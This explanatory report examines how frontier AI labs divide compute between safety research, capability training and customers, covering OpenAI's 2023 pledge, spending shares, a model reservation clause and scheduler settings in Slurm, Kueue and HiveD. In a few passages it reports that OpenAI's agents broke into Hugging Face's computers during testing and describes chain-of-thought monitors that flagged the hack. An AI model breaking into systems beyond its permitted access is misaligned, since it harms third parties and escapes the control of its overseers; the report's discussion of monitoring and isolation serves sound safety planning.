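# Allocating shared compute between safety research and capability training

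## How a lab's compute is divided and why safety research competes for it

Frontier AI labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are the companies that train the most capable AI models. Each uses its AI chips to train new models, serve existing models to customers, and study how to keep models from causing harm. The chips' processing capacity is called compute, and it is a lab's main input.

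Labs, researchers and policy groups have proposed reserving part of this compute for safety research. In 2023, OpenAI pledged 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then. Such a reservation sets aside an amount or share of compute that safety researchers may use whenever they ask for it. Because the chips already have users, a lab that keeps its promise has to take compute away from some of them.

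### The cluster and its users

A graphics processing unit (GPU) is a chip that performs many simple calculations in parallel, which is the kind of arithmetic AI models require. One GPU is far too small to train a frontier model, so labs usually install several in each server and link the servers with a fast network to form a GPU cluster, letting thousands of chips work on one model together. Engineers measure a cluster's capacity in GPU-hours. A GPU-hour is one chip running for one hour, so 10,000 GPUs supply 240,000 GPU-hours a day.

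Users reach the chips through a scheduler, the software that assigns work to them. A researcher submits a job, which is a program with a request for a certain number of GPUs. If too few are free, the job waits in a queue. Utilisation is the fraction of the cluster's GPU-hours that jobs occupy. A long job regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of its state from which it can resume if the scheduler stops it or a chip fails. If a lab promises safety researchers a share of the cluster, the promise takes effect only when someone writes it into the scheduler's rules.

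*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), an economic model of rules for slowing AI development, divides a lab's work into customer services, capability research and safety research. Customer services involve running finished models (inference) to answer questions, write code and do other paid work. Capability research trains stronger models and runs experiments to find better training methods. Safety research tries to make models less likely to cause harm. Its main branches are alignment, which tries to give models the goals their developers intend; interpretability, which studies models' inner workings; and testing.

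Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, estimates that OpenAI spent roughly $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024. Only about $500 million of that went to the final training runs of models it released, such as GPT-4.5. The rest paid for scaling experiments, synthetic data, basic research and similar work. The estimate covers one company in one year, but it suggests that taking chips from capability research may mean cutting many smaller experiments, which slows a lab in a different way from lengthening its largest training run.

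Safety and capability research are also hard to separate. Work that makes a model follow its instructions more faithfully may make it both safer and a better product. Capability spillover is progress in capability that results from safety research.

Uses of a lab's compute compete because a GPU working on a large model generally runs one job at a time. That job's data fill the GPU's memory, and other chips in the same job wait for its results. Unused GPU time also can't be saved for later. So when safety researchers start a job on 100 GPUs in a full cluster, other users have 100 fewer. An experiment waits longer in the queue, a training run uses fewer chips, or customers get slower answers and tighter usage limits.

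### One pool, bought well ahead

All this matters mainly when a lab has no chips to spare, and Anthropic's public accounts indicate that it has none. The company filed for a stock-market listing on October 26, 2026, according to The Indian Express's *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026), and the registration statement describes how it buys and uses compute.

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) quotes Anthropic's description of its compute as "a single, fungible pool". Anthropic divides this pool among research, model development, serving customers and internal use, and states that demand for compute has historically exceeded available capacity. It does not disclose how it decides the split among training, research and serving, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Tom's Hardware, 2026).

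A lab's chips are only roughly fungible (interchangeable). Tom's Hardware lists four families in Anthropic's fleet: Amazon's Trainium, Google's TPUs, and GPUs from Nvidia and AMD. Software tuned for one family usually needs work before it runs well on another. Anthropic warns investors that if its needs change, it may hold leased or dedicated infrastructure that is poorly suited to the new ones. A safety team could therefore receive the promised number of chips but be unable to run its experiments on them.

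When customers want more compute than a lab can supply, every chip used for safety research could have earned revenue instead. In the first half of 2025, Anthropic took in $1.16 billion in revenue and spent $1.02 billion on serving customers, or about $1.14 of revenue per dollar of serving cost. In the first half of 2026, it took in $16.29 billion and spent $2.38 billion, or about $6.84 per dollar. These are averages, and an additional customer may well bring in less than the average one. Even so, a manager who moves chips from customers to safety research in 2026 probably gives up far more revenue per chip than in 2025.

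Buying more chips would ease the competition for compute, but a lab's supply is close to fixed over a few months. Anthropic procures most of its compute under multi-year commitments made well before the capacity goes into use, and Tom's Hardware puts the lead time at 12 to 18 months. Whether or not it uses the capacity, the company owes Google at least $114.5 billion between April 2026 and July 2033, and Amazon at least $110 billion between May 2026 and April 2036. When demand exceeds supply, it can buy compute at short notice, typically at a higher cost per unit.

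A lab's supply of compute can grow substantially over a year or more. Anthropic spent $1.39 billion on compute and infrastructure in the second quarter of 2025 and $5.56 billion in the same quarter of 2026, according to figures Gan takes from the registration statement. A lab growing at that pace could fill a safety reservation entirely from new deliveries, without taking existing chips from any team. Capability researchers and customers would receive fewer new chips. This is probably easier to get approved than taking chips away, but they lose just as many GPU-hours if they would otherwise have received the new chips.

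### How Anthropic and OpenAI divide their spending

Serving paying customers accounted for at most 38 percent of Anthropic's compute spending in 2025 and at most 27 percent in the first half of 2026, as Gan reports from the registration statement. The 2026 figure includes the whole cost of revenue, the accounting line for serving customers, so the true share is lower if part of that line paid for something other than compute.

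The remaining 73 percent covers free users, Anthropic's own use of its Claude models, and safety work, as well as capability research. Tom's Hardware estimates that free access cost at most $640 million of the $8.95 billion that Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. That leaves at least $5.93 billion, or about 66 percent, for training, research and internal use together. Anthropic estimated that safety work used about 6 percent of its research compute in one week of 2026.

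The evidence for OpenAI is less direct. Epoch AI estimates that about three quarters of the company's compute spending went to research and development in 2024, and about half in 2025. It based the 2024 estimate on press reports of OpenAI's compute expenses and its own calculations of what released models cost to train.

| Lab and period | Research and development | Paying customers | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
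| OpenAI, 2024 | about 75% | not separated from other uses | Epoch AI's estimate |
| OpenAI, 2025 | about 50% | not separated from other uses | Epoch AI's estimate |
| Anthropic, 2025 | at least 62%, with free users and internal use included | at most 38% | registration statement |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | at least 66%, with internal use included | at most 27% | registration statement |

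The share of compute used for research and development fell at OpenAI, while the share used to serve paying customers fell at Anthropic. The categories and methods differ too much for a close comparison, but both labs' splits changed within two years. Spending can also rise while its share of the total falls. Epoch AI put OpenAI's research and development compute at about $5 billion in 2024 and projected about $9 billion for 2025, even as its share fell.

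These are all shares of spending, which may differ from shares of chips. Suppose a lab rents 9,000 GPUs on long contracts at $2 an hour each and another 1,000 at short notice at $4 an hour each (both prices are invented), and uses the expensive ones for customers. If customers use 4,500 GPUs in all, they have 45 percent of the chips but account for 50 percent of the spending, or $11,000 of the $22,000 the lab spends each hour.

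### A cluster of 10,000 GPUs

A hypothetical cluster of 10,000 identical GPUs illustrates the trade-offs. All of them are busy, with 5,000 used for capability research, 500 for safety research and 4,500 for serving customers. These proportions come from the reference allocation in Gan's model, which he assumed rather than measured. They are close to Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI in 2025, but the customer share is well above Anthropic's in 2026. Real fleets are far larger. Epoch AI calculates that the power capacity of OpenAI's data centres is equivalent to about 1.7 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia GPU.

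The lab now reserves 1,000 more GPUs for safety research, or 24,000 more GPU-hours a day. This raises safety's entitlement from 500 GPUs to 1,500. The effect on everyone else depends heavily on where the added GPUs come from.

| Source of the 1,000 GPUs | Capability research | Safety research | Customer services |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the reservation | 5,000 | 500 | 4,500 |
| Capability research alone | 4,000 | 1,500 | 4,500 |
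| Customers alone | 5,000 | 1,500 | 3,500 |
| Both, in proportion to size | 4,474 | 1,500 | 4,026 |

If the chips for safety research all come from capability research, capability research loses 20 percent of its chips. If they all come from the chips that serve customers, that group shrinks by 22 percent. If both contribute in proportion to their size, each loses about 10.5 percent.

### Two aims for a reservation

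People who ask for compute to be reserved for safety research may want safety researchers to have enough for their work, capability training to slow down, or both. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has connected the two aims, arguing, in Gan's summary, that slower capability gains could allow another year or two for alignment, interpretability and testing.

A rule can nevertheless achieve either aim without the other. Gan describes a "safety floor" that moves compute from customers to safety research and leaves capability research alone. In the example, safety researchers would get their 1,000 GPUs and capability training would continue at the same pace. He also describes a pause in which all compute serves customers, which stops capability research but also takes away the 500 GPUs that safety researchers had.

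Other rules both increase compute for safety research and limit compute for capability research. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting and policy group, has given the example of reserving at least 70 percent of compute for customers and at least 25 percent for published safety research. Of the 10,000 GPUs, safety research would then rise to at least 2,500, and capability research would fall from 5,000 to at most 500.

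The aims also require different measurements. A lab can judge whether safety researchers have enough compute by checking whether their jobs start promptly and get the GPUs they request. To judge whether capability training has slowed, it must first measure displacement, which is the compute that other users lose because of the reservation, after accounting for lending and any new supply.

Suppose the 1,000 GPUs reserved for safety research come from capability research. Safety researchers use them half the time, and the lab lends them back to capability research for the other half. Safety researchers still get every hour they asked for, while capability research loses the equivalent of about 500 GPUs instead of 1,000, not counting time lost to stopping and restarting jobs. Someone who cares only about the supply of compute to safety research has no reason to object to the lending, but someone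 who wanted the reservation to slow capability training would want the idle chips to go to customers or stay idle.

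## Stating how much compute is promised

A promise to reserve 1,000 GPUs for safety research is clear when a lab makes it, but a year later the lab may have twice as many chips, and the team that asked for the GPUs may no longer exist. Whoever drafts the promise has to choose between a fixed amount and a share of the lab's compute. If they choose a share, they must specify what it is a share of. They must also set the delivery period, say who may use the compute, and define safety work. OpenAI left most of these questions open in 2023, and the company and members of its safety team later disagreed about what it had promised.

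### OpenAI's pledge of July 2023

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a new research team led by Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment. The team had four years to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves, a problem OpenAI called superintelligence alignment. The company said it was starting the team and "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort", and that the compute would go to superintelligence alignment "over the next four years". It called the team its "chief basic research bet" but expected "many teams to contribute".

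The words "secured to date" limit the pledge to compute that OpenAI had obtained by July 2023, but people soon left them out. Leike himself wrote on Twitter that "20% of compute is not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023). A year later, US senators asking about the pledge described it as 20 percent of the company's computing resources.

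The team lasted about ten months. In May 2024, Sutskever and Leike left, and OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 people and reassigned its members. Days later, Fortune published Kahn's investigation, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (2024). Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that the team had never received anything close to 20 percent of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023.

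OpenAI set compute budgets every quarter. Between budget meetings, researchers could ask for "flex" compute, or extra GPUs for new projects. According to Kahn's sources, executives routinely refused the Superalignment team's flex requests. The team still published research, including experiments in which a weaker model controlled a stronger one, but one source said the shortage had held back its more ambitious ideas. Leike wrote publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

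Kahn's sources spoke anonymously, and they disagreed about when the trouble began. Most said it got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire Sam Altman, the chief executive. One said it had been there from the start. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions, and he doesn't say how much compute the team received. In 2026, The New Yorker reported 1 to 2 percent. The same numbers appear in Kahn's article, but only as one source's example of how OpenAI might have spread the compute over the four years, so they don't confirm The New Yorker's figure.

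That source said nobody had told the team how the company would calculate the 20 percent. The figure could have meant 20 percent in each of the four years, 5 percent in each, or 1 or 2 percent a year for three years and most of the compute in the fourth.

In its 2024 reply to the senators, OpenAI said it had committed at least 20 percent of the compute it had secured to AI safety "over a multi-year period". It said the commitment had always covered safety efforts across the company and that OpenAI was still upholding it. Altman said the same in public.

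The original announcement partly supports OpenAI. It assigned the compute to a problem and expected several teams to work on it. It did not require the company to spread the compute evenly over time, and the research plan gave a reason to use it late. OpenAI wanted to first build an automated alignment researcher about as good as a person, and then run it on "vast amounts of compute".

"AI safety" is much broader than superintelligence alignment. In 2023, OpenAI described the new team's work as additional to its existing work on misuse, bias and the safety of current models such as ChatGPT. That suggests the 20 percent was not meant for that existing work. The pledge's four years run until July 2027, so OpenAI probably had not technically broken it when it disbanded the team. But if Kahn's sources are right, the team got far less than its members could reasonably have expected from the announcement.

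### How a fixed amount shrinks

How much compute OpenAI owed depends on which reading of its pledge is right and how fast the company grows. If a lab with 10,000 GPUs made the same pledge, 20 percent of its starting stock would be 2,000 GPUs. The table compares four readings over 48 months, with the lab's GPU stock doubling either every year or every six months.

| Reading of the pledge | GPUs in years 1 to 3 | GPUs in year 4 | Total GPU-hours | Share of all compute, yearly doubling | Share of all compute, six-month doubling |
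|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of the starting stock every year | 2,000 | 2,000 | 70 million | 3.7% | 0.43% |
| 5% of the starting stock every year | 500 | 500 | 17.5 million | 0.92% | 0.11% |
| 2% for three years, then 14% | 200 | 1,400 | 17.5 million | 0.92% | 0.11% |
| 20% of whatever the lab has at the time | 2,000 at first, then rising | still rising | 379 million (yearly doubling) or 3.2 billion (six-month) | 20% | 20% |

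The percentages compare a fixed amount of compute with a growing stock. If the stock doubles every year, it is 2^t times its starting size after t years. Over four years it supplies (2^4 − 1) / ln 2, or about 21.6, times what the starting stock could supply in one year. Twenty percent of the starting stock supplies 0.2 × 4, or 0.8, times that yearly amount over the same period. The share is therefore 0.8 / 21.6, or 3.7 percent. If the stock doubles every six months, the total is (4^4 − 1) / ln 4, or about 184, and the share falls to 0.43 percent.

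The share also falls steeply within the four years. On the day of the pledge, 2,000 GPUs are 20 percent of the cluster. By the end, they are 1.25 percent if the cluster has doubled in size every year, and less than 0.1 percent if it has doubled every six months.

Both growth rates are plausible. Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure quadrupled between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, equivalent to doubling every six months. Epoch AI's estimates for OpenAI imply that total compute spending rose from about $6.7 billion in 2024 to about $18 billion in 2025, doubling roughly every eight months. Spending doesn't track the number of chips exactly, but these figures suggest that even the 20-percent-every-year reading would leave safety research with a low single-digit percentage share, or less.

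Over the team's ten months, an even schedule for 20 percent of the starting stock would have averaged about 15 percent of the lab's current compute with yearly doubling, and 11 percent with six-month doubling. If The New Yorker's figure of 1 to 2 percent is a share of OpenAI's compute in those months, the team got less than a fifth of that. But the schedule of 2 percent for three years would have averaged only 1.1 to 1.5 percent over the same months. OpenAI never publicly settled the schedule, so the reported share could be a serious breach or what was promised for that period.

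Promising a share of compute avoids the shrinkage. Gan assumes a lab whose compute doubles every six months, so a constant 5 percent share gives safety researchers twice as many GPUs after half a year. But the allocation can grow beyond what the researchers can use. Twenty percent of the example cluster gives a team of 25 people 80 GPUs each. After two years of six-month doubling, the same share gives the same 25 people 1,280 each, which they could probably use only if AI systems ran many of the experiments.

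Fixed amounts protect researchers when a lab's cluster shrinks, for instance because a supplier fails to deliver. They're also easier to plan around, since a researcher knows that 1,500 GPUs will be there next spring. A drafter can protect researchers' share as the cluster grows, too, by promising 15 percent of the cluster or 1,500 GPUs, whichever is larger. Safety researchers would then be entitled to 3,000 GPUs if the cluster grew to 20,000, and would keep 1,500 rather than 1,200 if it shrank to 8,000.

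The period needs similar care, because a lab that owes a four-year total can postpone nearly all of it, and nobody can show a breach until the four years end. Waiting could be reasonable if automated researchers will soon make each GPU-hour more productive. But in Gan's model, safety knowledge gained early reduces the danger at every later stage, which favours spending sooner. Early experiments may also be needed to build the automated researchers.

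A very short period would be impractical because researchers use many GPUs during a large experiment and few while they analyse the results. A quarter seems a sensible compromise. It matches the budget cycle Kahn describes at OpenAI, and a team that has been refused compute finds out within three months whether the lab will make up the shortfall.

### A share of what

The word "secured" is ambiguous even before the lab grows, because labs order chips long before they arrive. A lab with 10,000 GPUs running and another 10,000 on order could say it has secured either 10,000 or 20,000, so 20 percent of its secured compute could be 2,000 GPUs or 4,000. Counting only chips in service is easier to check, provided the lab counts again as new ones arrive.

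The next choice is whether to state the share as a percentage of all compute or of research compute. In the example cluster, the original 500 safety GPUs are 5 percent of the total but 9 percent of the 5,500 used for research. Anthropic estimated that safety work took about 6 percent of its research compute in one week. Safety's share of its total compute would have been only about 4.4 percent even if research included all of the 73 percent of compute spending that did not serve paying customers.

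A lab can also define "research" for itself. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said that long-term, foundational research accounted for most of the company's compute and investment, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026). Epoch AI had estimated that all research and development took only about half of OpenAI's compute spending in 2025. The two statements may refer to different dates or use different definitions, but a safety team entitled to a tenth of "research compute" would need to know which definition applied.

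A promised share of research compute can also shrink because customers want more. If the lab moves 1,000 GPUs from capability research to serving customers, research compute falls from 5,500 GPUs to 4,500, and safety researchers who were promised a tenth of it go from 550 to 450. A share of all the lab's compute would stay the same, because moving chips between uses doesn't change the total.

Outside proposals differ in the same way. Bengio and colleagues called in 2024 for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use, as Gan reports. Those budgets include salaries, so the proposal does not fix an amount of compute. If a lab applied it to compute alone and took the GPUs from capability research, safety would need 1,833 GPUs, a third of the 5,500 used for research. If the GPUs came from customers and capability research kept its 5,000, safety would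 need 2,500, because the research total would rise to 7,500. The AI Futures Project's example of 25 percent of all compute for published safety research also comes to 2,500.

In September 2026, Chen told MIT Technology Review that OpenAI had moved between 5 and 10 percent of its computing resources from training new models to safety work, especially monitoring, according to a summary of the interview in *Media Monitor* (2026). The interview followed the disclosure that OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, had broken into the computers of the AI company Hugging Face during testing.

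Chen's percentage could be a share of all compute, which would move 500 to 1,000 GPUs in the example cluster, or a share of the compute that had been training models, which would move at most half as many. The percentage also measures a change, so OpenAI's total compute for safety depends on how much it was already using for safety work.

| Promise, proposal or report | What the share is taken from | Safety GPUs in the example cluster |
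|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 2023 pledge, 20% every year | compute secured by the date of the pledge | 2,000, fixed |
| Bengio and colleagues, at least a third | research and development budgets | 1,833 to 2,500, if applied to compute |
| AI Futures Project, at least 25% | all compute | 2,500 |
| OpenAI's 2026 shift, 5% to 10% | all compute, on the wider reading | 1,000 to 1,500, including the original 500 |

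The pledge and the two outside proposals provide similar amounts of compute on the first day. If the lab's total compute doubles every year and its other proportions stay the same, the fixed pledge still provides 2,000 GPUs after two years. By then, a third of research compute is between 7,300 and 10,000 GPUs, and a quarter of all compute is 10,000.

### Who may use the compute, and for what

A promise to a particular team lasts only as long as the team does. Superalignment existed for about ten of the 48 months that the pledge covered. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reports that in July 2026 OpenAI merged its safety and research groups under a new vice president as its head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, was leaving. The company has also broken up the group that assessed catastrophic risks from its models, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split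 up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*. Reorganisations can have good reasons, but each of these would have left unclear who inherited a promise made to the old team.

A promise of compute to safety work in general survives a reorganisation but may have no owner. If a manager turns down a researcher's request, the researcher can't easily call it a breach, because the lab can say the compute is going to other safety work. A reservation should work even when a team has no influential advocate. Kahn's sources said that without Sutskever, the Superalignment team had nobody with enough influence to win its share of compute.

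One solution is to promise the compute for a specific purpose and let whoever holds a named post claim it. That person should not report to the executive whose projects would lose the GPUs. After a merger like OpenAI's, one vice president may have to weigh a safety request against their own training run.

How much compute the promise requires then depends on the definition of safety work. Suppose 400 of the 5,000 GPUs in capability research are training models to follow instructions more faithfully. Under a loose definition, the lab could relabel this as safety work and report 900 safety GPUs instead of 500 without reassigning any. A narrow definition, such as superintelligence alignment, makes relabeling harder but leaves out useful research on the models people use today.

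The AI Futures Project's proposal counts only safety research that the lab makes public, so outsiders can read the results and judge whether the label fits. But some safety findings are dangerous to publish, such as a test that reveals how to get weapons instructions out of a model. A lab could show those to an independent reviewer instead. Even published safety research can also improve capabilities. A drafter can still ask what an experiment's main purpose is, but someone will have to label the jobs and others will have to check the labels.

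### Whether monitoring counts

Monitoring is the hardest case because it clearly serves safety and can use a lot of compute. OpenAI now has specialised language models read its models' chains of thought, the reasoning they write out while working on a task. People review what the monitors flag. In August 2026, OpenAI said that a new monitoring system for its riskiest work added about 20 percent to the compute cost of the work it covered (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). The company said it would not bill customers for the extra cost.

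This 20 percent is added to the compute that certain jobs use and is unrelated to the 20 percent of 2023. Its share of the company's total compute depends on how many jobs the system covers. Suppose the example lab monitors all of its capability research at the same rate and keeps the total for research and monitoring at 5,000 GPUs. Then 4,167 GPUs do the research and 833 run the monitors. If monitoring counts as safety work, the lab's safety total rises from 500 GPUs to 1,333, or 13 percent of the cluster, but safety researchers have the same number of GPUs as before.

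There is a fair case for counting monitoring toward the reservation, since it can stop harm already under way. According to *Media Monitor*, OpenAI said its new detection systems flagged a hack by its agents on September 20, 2026, within 15 minutes of the start. Monitoring also takes compute from capability research, which loses a sixth of its GPUs in the example. And if a lab has to supply compute for monitoring on top of its reservation, it may be tempted to monitor less.

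The amount of monitoring rises with the amount of training, so a lab could meet a safety minimum partly by training more models, each with its own monitors, and safety researchers could end up with nothing. If the reservation is meant to supply research, it should count experiments to develop better monitors but treat running the finished monitors as part of training. Someone who wants the reservation to slow capability training has reason to record the compute that monitors use, because that compute is unavailable for those training runs.

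OpenAI's pledge shows how much this choice matters. Suppose Chen's 5 to 10 percent is a share of all compute, and the company maintains it from the end of September 2026 until the pledge expires in July 2027. If OpenAI's stock of compute has doubled every year since 2023, those nine months would supply 59 to 118 percent of what the pledge requires over its full four years under the 20-percent-every-year reading. If the stock has doubled every six months, they would supply at least seven times the requirement. Under its broad reading of "AI safety", OpenAI could therefore meet most or all of a pledge of compute for solving superintelligence alignment by monitoring its own models.

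### A model clause

The example lab wants to raise safety research's entitlement from 500 to 1,500 GPUs and keep it from shrinking as the cluster grows. It could write the promise as follows.

1. From January 1, 2027, to December 31, 2030, the lab will keep 15 percent of its GPUs or 1,500 GPUs, whichever is more, available for safety research at all times. This includes the 500 GPUs that safety researchers already use.
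2. The 15 percent is a share of all working GPUs that the lab owns or rents, including those that serve customers. The lab will count them on the first day of each quarter. GPUs on order do not count until they are in service.
3. Safety researchers will receive the same mix of GPU models as capability researchers, with equally fast network connections.
4. If safety researchers request GPUs within this limit and the lab does not supply them, it will owe the missing GPU-hours in the following quarter, in addition to that quarter's amount. The lab may not count extra compute supplied in one quarter against a later one.
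5. Any researcher at the lab may use the GPUs for a project that the head of safety research has approved. The head of safety research reports to the board. If the post becomes vacant or the lab abolishes it, the board will appoint someone to exercise these rights within 30 days, and approved projects will continue in the meantime.
6. Safety research means experiments whose main purpose is to learn how to make AI models less likely to cause harm. It includes alignment, interpretability, and the development of tests and monitors. The lab will publish the results or, where publication would be dangerous, show them to an independent reviewer.
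7. Running monitors on the lab's own training runs or products does not count as safety research, and neither does training a model for release. The lab will report the compute used for monitoring separately.

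## Choosing between a separate cluster, a quota, priority and credits

The model clause makes 1,500 GPUs available to safety researchers at all times but does not specify how they get access. The lab could give them their own cluster, guarantee them a number of GPUs in the shared cluster, move their jobs to the front of the queue, or have managers grant them credits for GPU time. An administrator then has to configure the chosen method in a scheduler. The examples here use Slurm, an open-source scheduler common in research computing, and Kueue, which manages job queues on Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software across many machines.

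### A separate cluster

The lab sets aside 1,500 GPUs for safety jobs only. It can put the machines on their own network or separate them in software. GSI's *Slurm* (2023), a guide from a German physics laboratory, describes how an administrator can separate them in the Slurm job scheduler by creating a reservation that lists the machines, the period, and the users or accounts that may run jobs there.

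With a separate cluster, safety researchers wait only for each other, so their jobs start as promptly as before even if a capability team submits a thousand jobs. It is also easy to check that they have the compute they were promised, because anyone with access can count the machines.

The drawback of a separate cluster is idle time. If safety researchers use half of their 1,500 GPUs on average, 750 sit idle, which wastes 18,000 GPU-hours a day while other teams queue. The separation can also hurt safety researchers, because an experiment that needs 2,000 GPUs will never fit on their cluster, even when the rest of the lab has 3,000 free.

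A lab that wants the reservation to slow capability training may accept that waste. Isolation is also useful for safety, since the Hugging Face break-in gives a lab good reason to test AI agents on machines with no connection to its other systems. That probably requires isolating only a small cluster, not all 1,500 GPUs.

### A guaranteed quota in a shared cluster

A quota lets a team claim a set number of GPUs but doesn't assign it particular machines. In Kueue, each team has a queue with a "nominal quota", and an administrator groups the queues into a "cohort" whose members can borrow each other's unused quota.

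1. It adds the 200 GPUs to those that safety jobs already hold and compares the total with the quota of 1,500.
2. If the total is within the quota and enough GPUs are free, the job starts.
3. If the total is within the quota but other teams have borrowed the GPUs, Kueue stops some of the borrowers' jobs, provided the safety queue has permission to do that. Otherwise the job waits.
4. If the total exceeds 1,500, the job can start only on GPUs that other teams are not using.

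Kueue's *Administer Cluster Quotas* and *Cluster Queue* describe most of the settings. If the 1,000 added GPUs come from capability research, the example lab could choose these values.

| Setting | What it controls | Value in the example lab |
|---|---|---|
| nominalQuota | GPUs that a queue may claim | 1,500 for safety, 4,000 for capability research, 4,500 for customers |
| borrowingLimit | how far a queue may exceed its quota | 1,000 for capability research, or 0 if the lab wants to slow training |
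| lendingLimit | how much unused quota a queue lends out | 1,200 for safety, which keeps 300 GPUs out of borrowers' hands |
| reclaimWithinCohort | whether a queue may stop borrowers' jobs to recover its quota | "Any" for safety |

The last setting matters most because its default, "Never", lets a capability run that borrows 1,000 safety GPUs for a month keep them the whole time, even though the configuration still shows a safety quota of 1,500. "LowerPriority" lets safety researchers stop only jobs with a lower priority than their own, so a capability team could protect its borrowed GPUs by giving its jobs a high priority. "Any" prevents this by letting safety researchers stop the borrowing jobs regardless of priority.

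The quotas must also match the cluster's capacity. According to CoreWeave, a company that rents out GPU clusters, Kueue doesn't check this. An administrator could set quotas totaling 11,000 GPUs on a cluster of 10,000, and nobody would notice until teams tried to use more than 10,000 at once.

In Slurm, an administrator can attach a GPU limit to a "quality of service" (QOS), a label that users put on their jobs. A limit of 1,500 GPUs on safety jobs stops them from using more but doesn't guarantee them that many. To protect the 1,500, the lab has to cap everyone else at 8,500. SchedMD's *Quality of Service (QOS)* explains that since version 23.11, administrators can state such limits as percentages. A cap of 85 percent on all other users fits the model clause well, because it keeps 15 percent free for safety as the cluster grows.

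### How scattered GPUs defeat a quota

A quota counts GPUs, but many jobs also need GPUs that are close together. The parts of a training job exchange data constantly, and connections within a server are much faster than those between servers. *HiveD* (Zhao, Han and colleagues, 2020) describes a job that has a 40 percent slowdown when its GPUs are on different switches inside one server, and a fivefold slowdown when they are in different servers. All these placements use the same amount of quota.

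Suppose the example cluster has 1,250 servers with eight GPUs each, and every server has one GPU free. Then 1,250 GPUs are free, but a job that needs all eight GPUs of a single server can't start. In a shared cluster, other teams' jobs can scatter the free GPUs this way even when everyone stays within quota, whereas in a team's own cluster only its own jobs can.

Some teams waited longer in a shared cluster than they would have in a private one the size of their quota. Zhao, Han and colleagues simulated two months of recorded jobs from a cluster of 2,232 GPUs shared by 11 teams. Under high load, the extra wait reached more than 8,000 minutes (over five days), and queueing delays rose sevenfold on average. The maximum in their abstract is 1,000 minutes, which presumably leaves out the high-load runs.

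Two large teams with 37 percent of the total quota would have been better off leaving the shared cluster. When the researchers removed those teams and their GPUs from the simulation, the other nine teams waited significantly longer because they shared a smaller pool. A safety team in this position would have a sound reason to demand a separate cluster, but leaving would make the other teams wait longer.

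HiveD solves the problem by letting teams reserve groups of neighbouring GPUs, called "cells". A cell can be a single GPU, the GPUs attached to one switch or one processor, a server or a rack. A team's cells form its "virtual private cluster", but HiveD doesn't tie them to particular machines. When a job needs a cell, HiveD looks for a free one of that size. If there is none, it splits the next larger cell into equal parts, called buddies, and allocates one to the job. When a job ends, HiveD merges free buddies back into the larger cell.

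This procedure keeps as many large cells whole as possible. Zhao and colleagues prove that a team can always get any cell it has reserved, provided all the teams' cells initially fit into the cluster. Low-priority jobs can use idle cells until the owner wants them back. In tests on a 96-GPU cluster, HiveD removed the excess delays under all three schedulers tested, and teams waited much less than in private clusters. By 2020, Microsoft had used it for over a year on more than 1,000 GPUs. HiveD's developers ran these tests themselves on clusters far smaller than a frontier lab's, but the proof does not depend on cluster size.

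For the example lab, 1,500 GPUs would become 187 whole servers and half of another. Under the model clause, safety researchers get equally fast network connections, but the lab could still give them 1,500 scattered GPUs. A drafter could add a requirement that at least 1,024 of the GPUs be in 128 whole servers on the same part of the network.

Kueue now handles part of this. Its *Topology-Aware Scheduling* feature, still in beta but on by default, lets a job require that all its GPUs be in one rack or one larger block. Kueue counts the free capacity in each before starting the job. The job then runs at full speed, but it may have to wait for a suitable rack even when its team has unused quota. Version 0.20 added an early-stage option, described in Kueue's *Preemption*, to stop other jobs when the free GPUs are too scattered.

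A simpler method is to label 188 servers in neighbouring racks as a separate type of hardware, give the safety queue the quota for that type, and let other teams borrow that quota. Unlike HiveD, this method can't substitute other machines when some break down.

Newer hardware seems to be making the problem worse. CoreWeave's *Quota Isn't Enough* (2026), the announcement for an October 2026 conference session, says scattered capacity is widening the gap between having a GPU quota and having a job running, as manufacturers now build systems that fill an entire rack. CoreWeave sells services for such systems, but its claim agrees with HiveD's findings.

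### Priority in the queue

Priority moves safety jobs ahead of others without setting any GPUs aside. Slurm ranks waiting jobs by a score. It rates each job between 0 and 1 on several factors, such as how long it has waited, how much its user has run recently and which QOS it has. *Fair Tree* (Cox and Morrison, 2014) explains that Slurm then multiplies each rating by a weight the administrator sets and adds up the results.

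A lab can create a QOS for safety jobs and give it the highest rating, but how much this raises their priority depends on the weights. Suppose the weights are 5,000 for recent use, 1,000 for waiting time and 2,000 for QOS. A new safety job from a heavy user, with a rating of 0.2 for recent use, scores 2,000 + 1,000 = 3,000. A capability job from a light user, with a rating of 0.9 and the longest possible wait, scores 4,500 + 1,000 = 5,500 and goes first. Safety jobs are guaranteed to go first only if the QOS weight exceeds 6,000, the sum of the other two. Checking a promise of "top priority" therefore requires knowing the weights.

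The recent-use factor can itself favour safety research. SchedMD's *Fair Tree Fairshare Algorithm* describes Slurm's default method, which gives each account a share S of the cluster, tracks its share U of recent use, and puts accounts with a higher ratio S/U first. If safety has a 15 percent share of the cluster and 5 percent of recent use, its ratio is 3. The rest of the lab has an 85 percent share and 95 percent of recent use, for a ratio of 0.89, so safety jobs go first. If safety's recent use rises to 30 percent, its ratio falls to 0.5 and the rest of the lab's rises to 1.2, so their jobs go first. Fair-share pulls safety's average use toward 15 percent when everyone has jobs waiting, but it doesn't ensure that a GPU is free on a given day.

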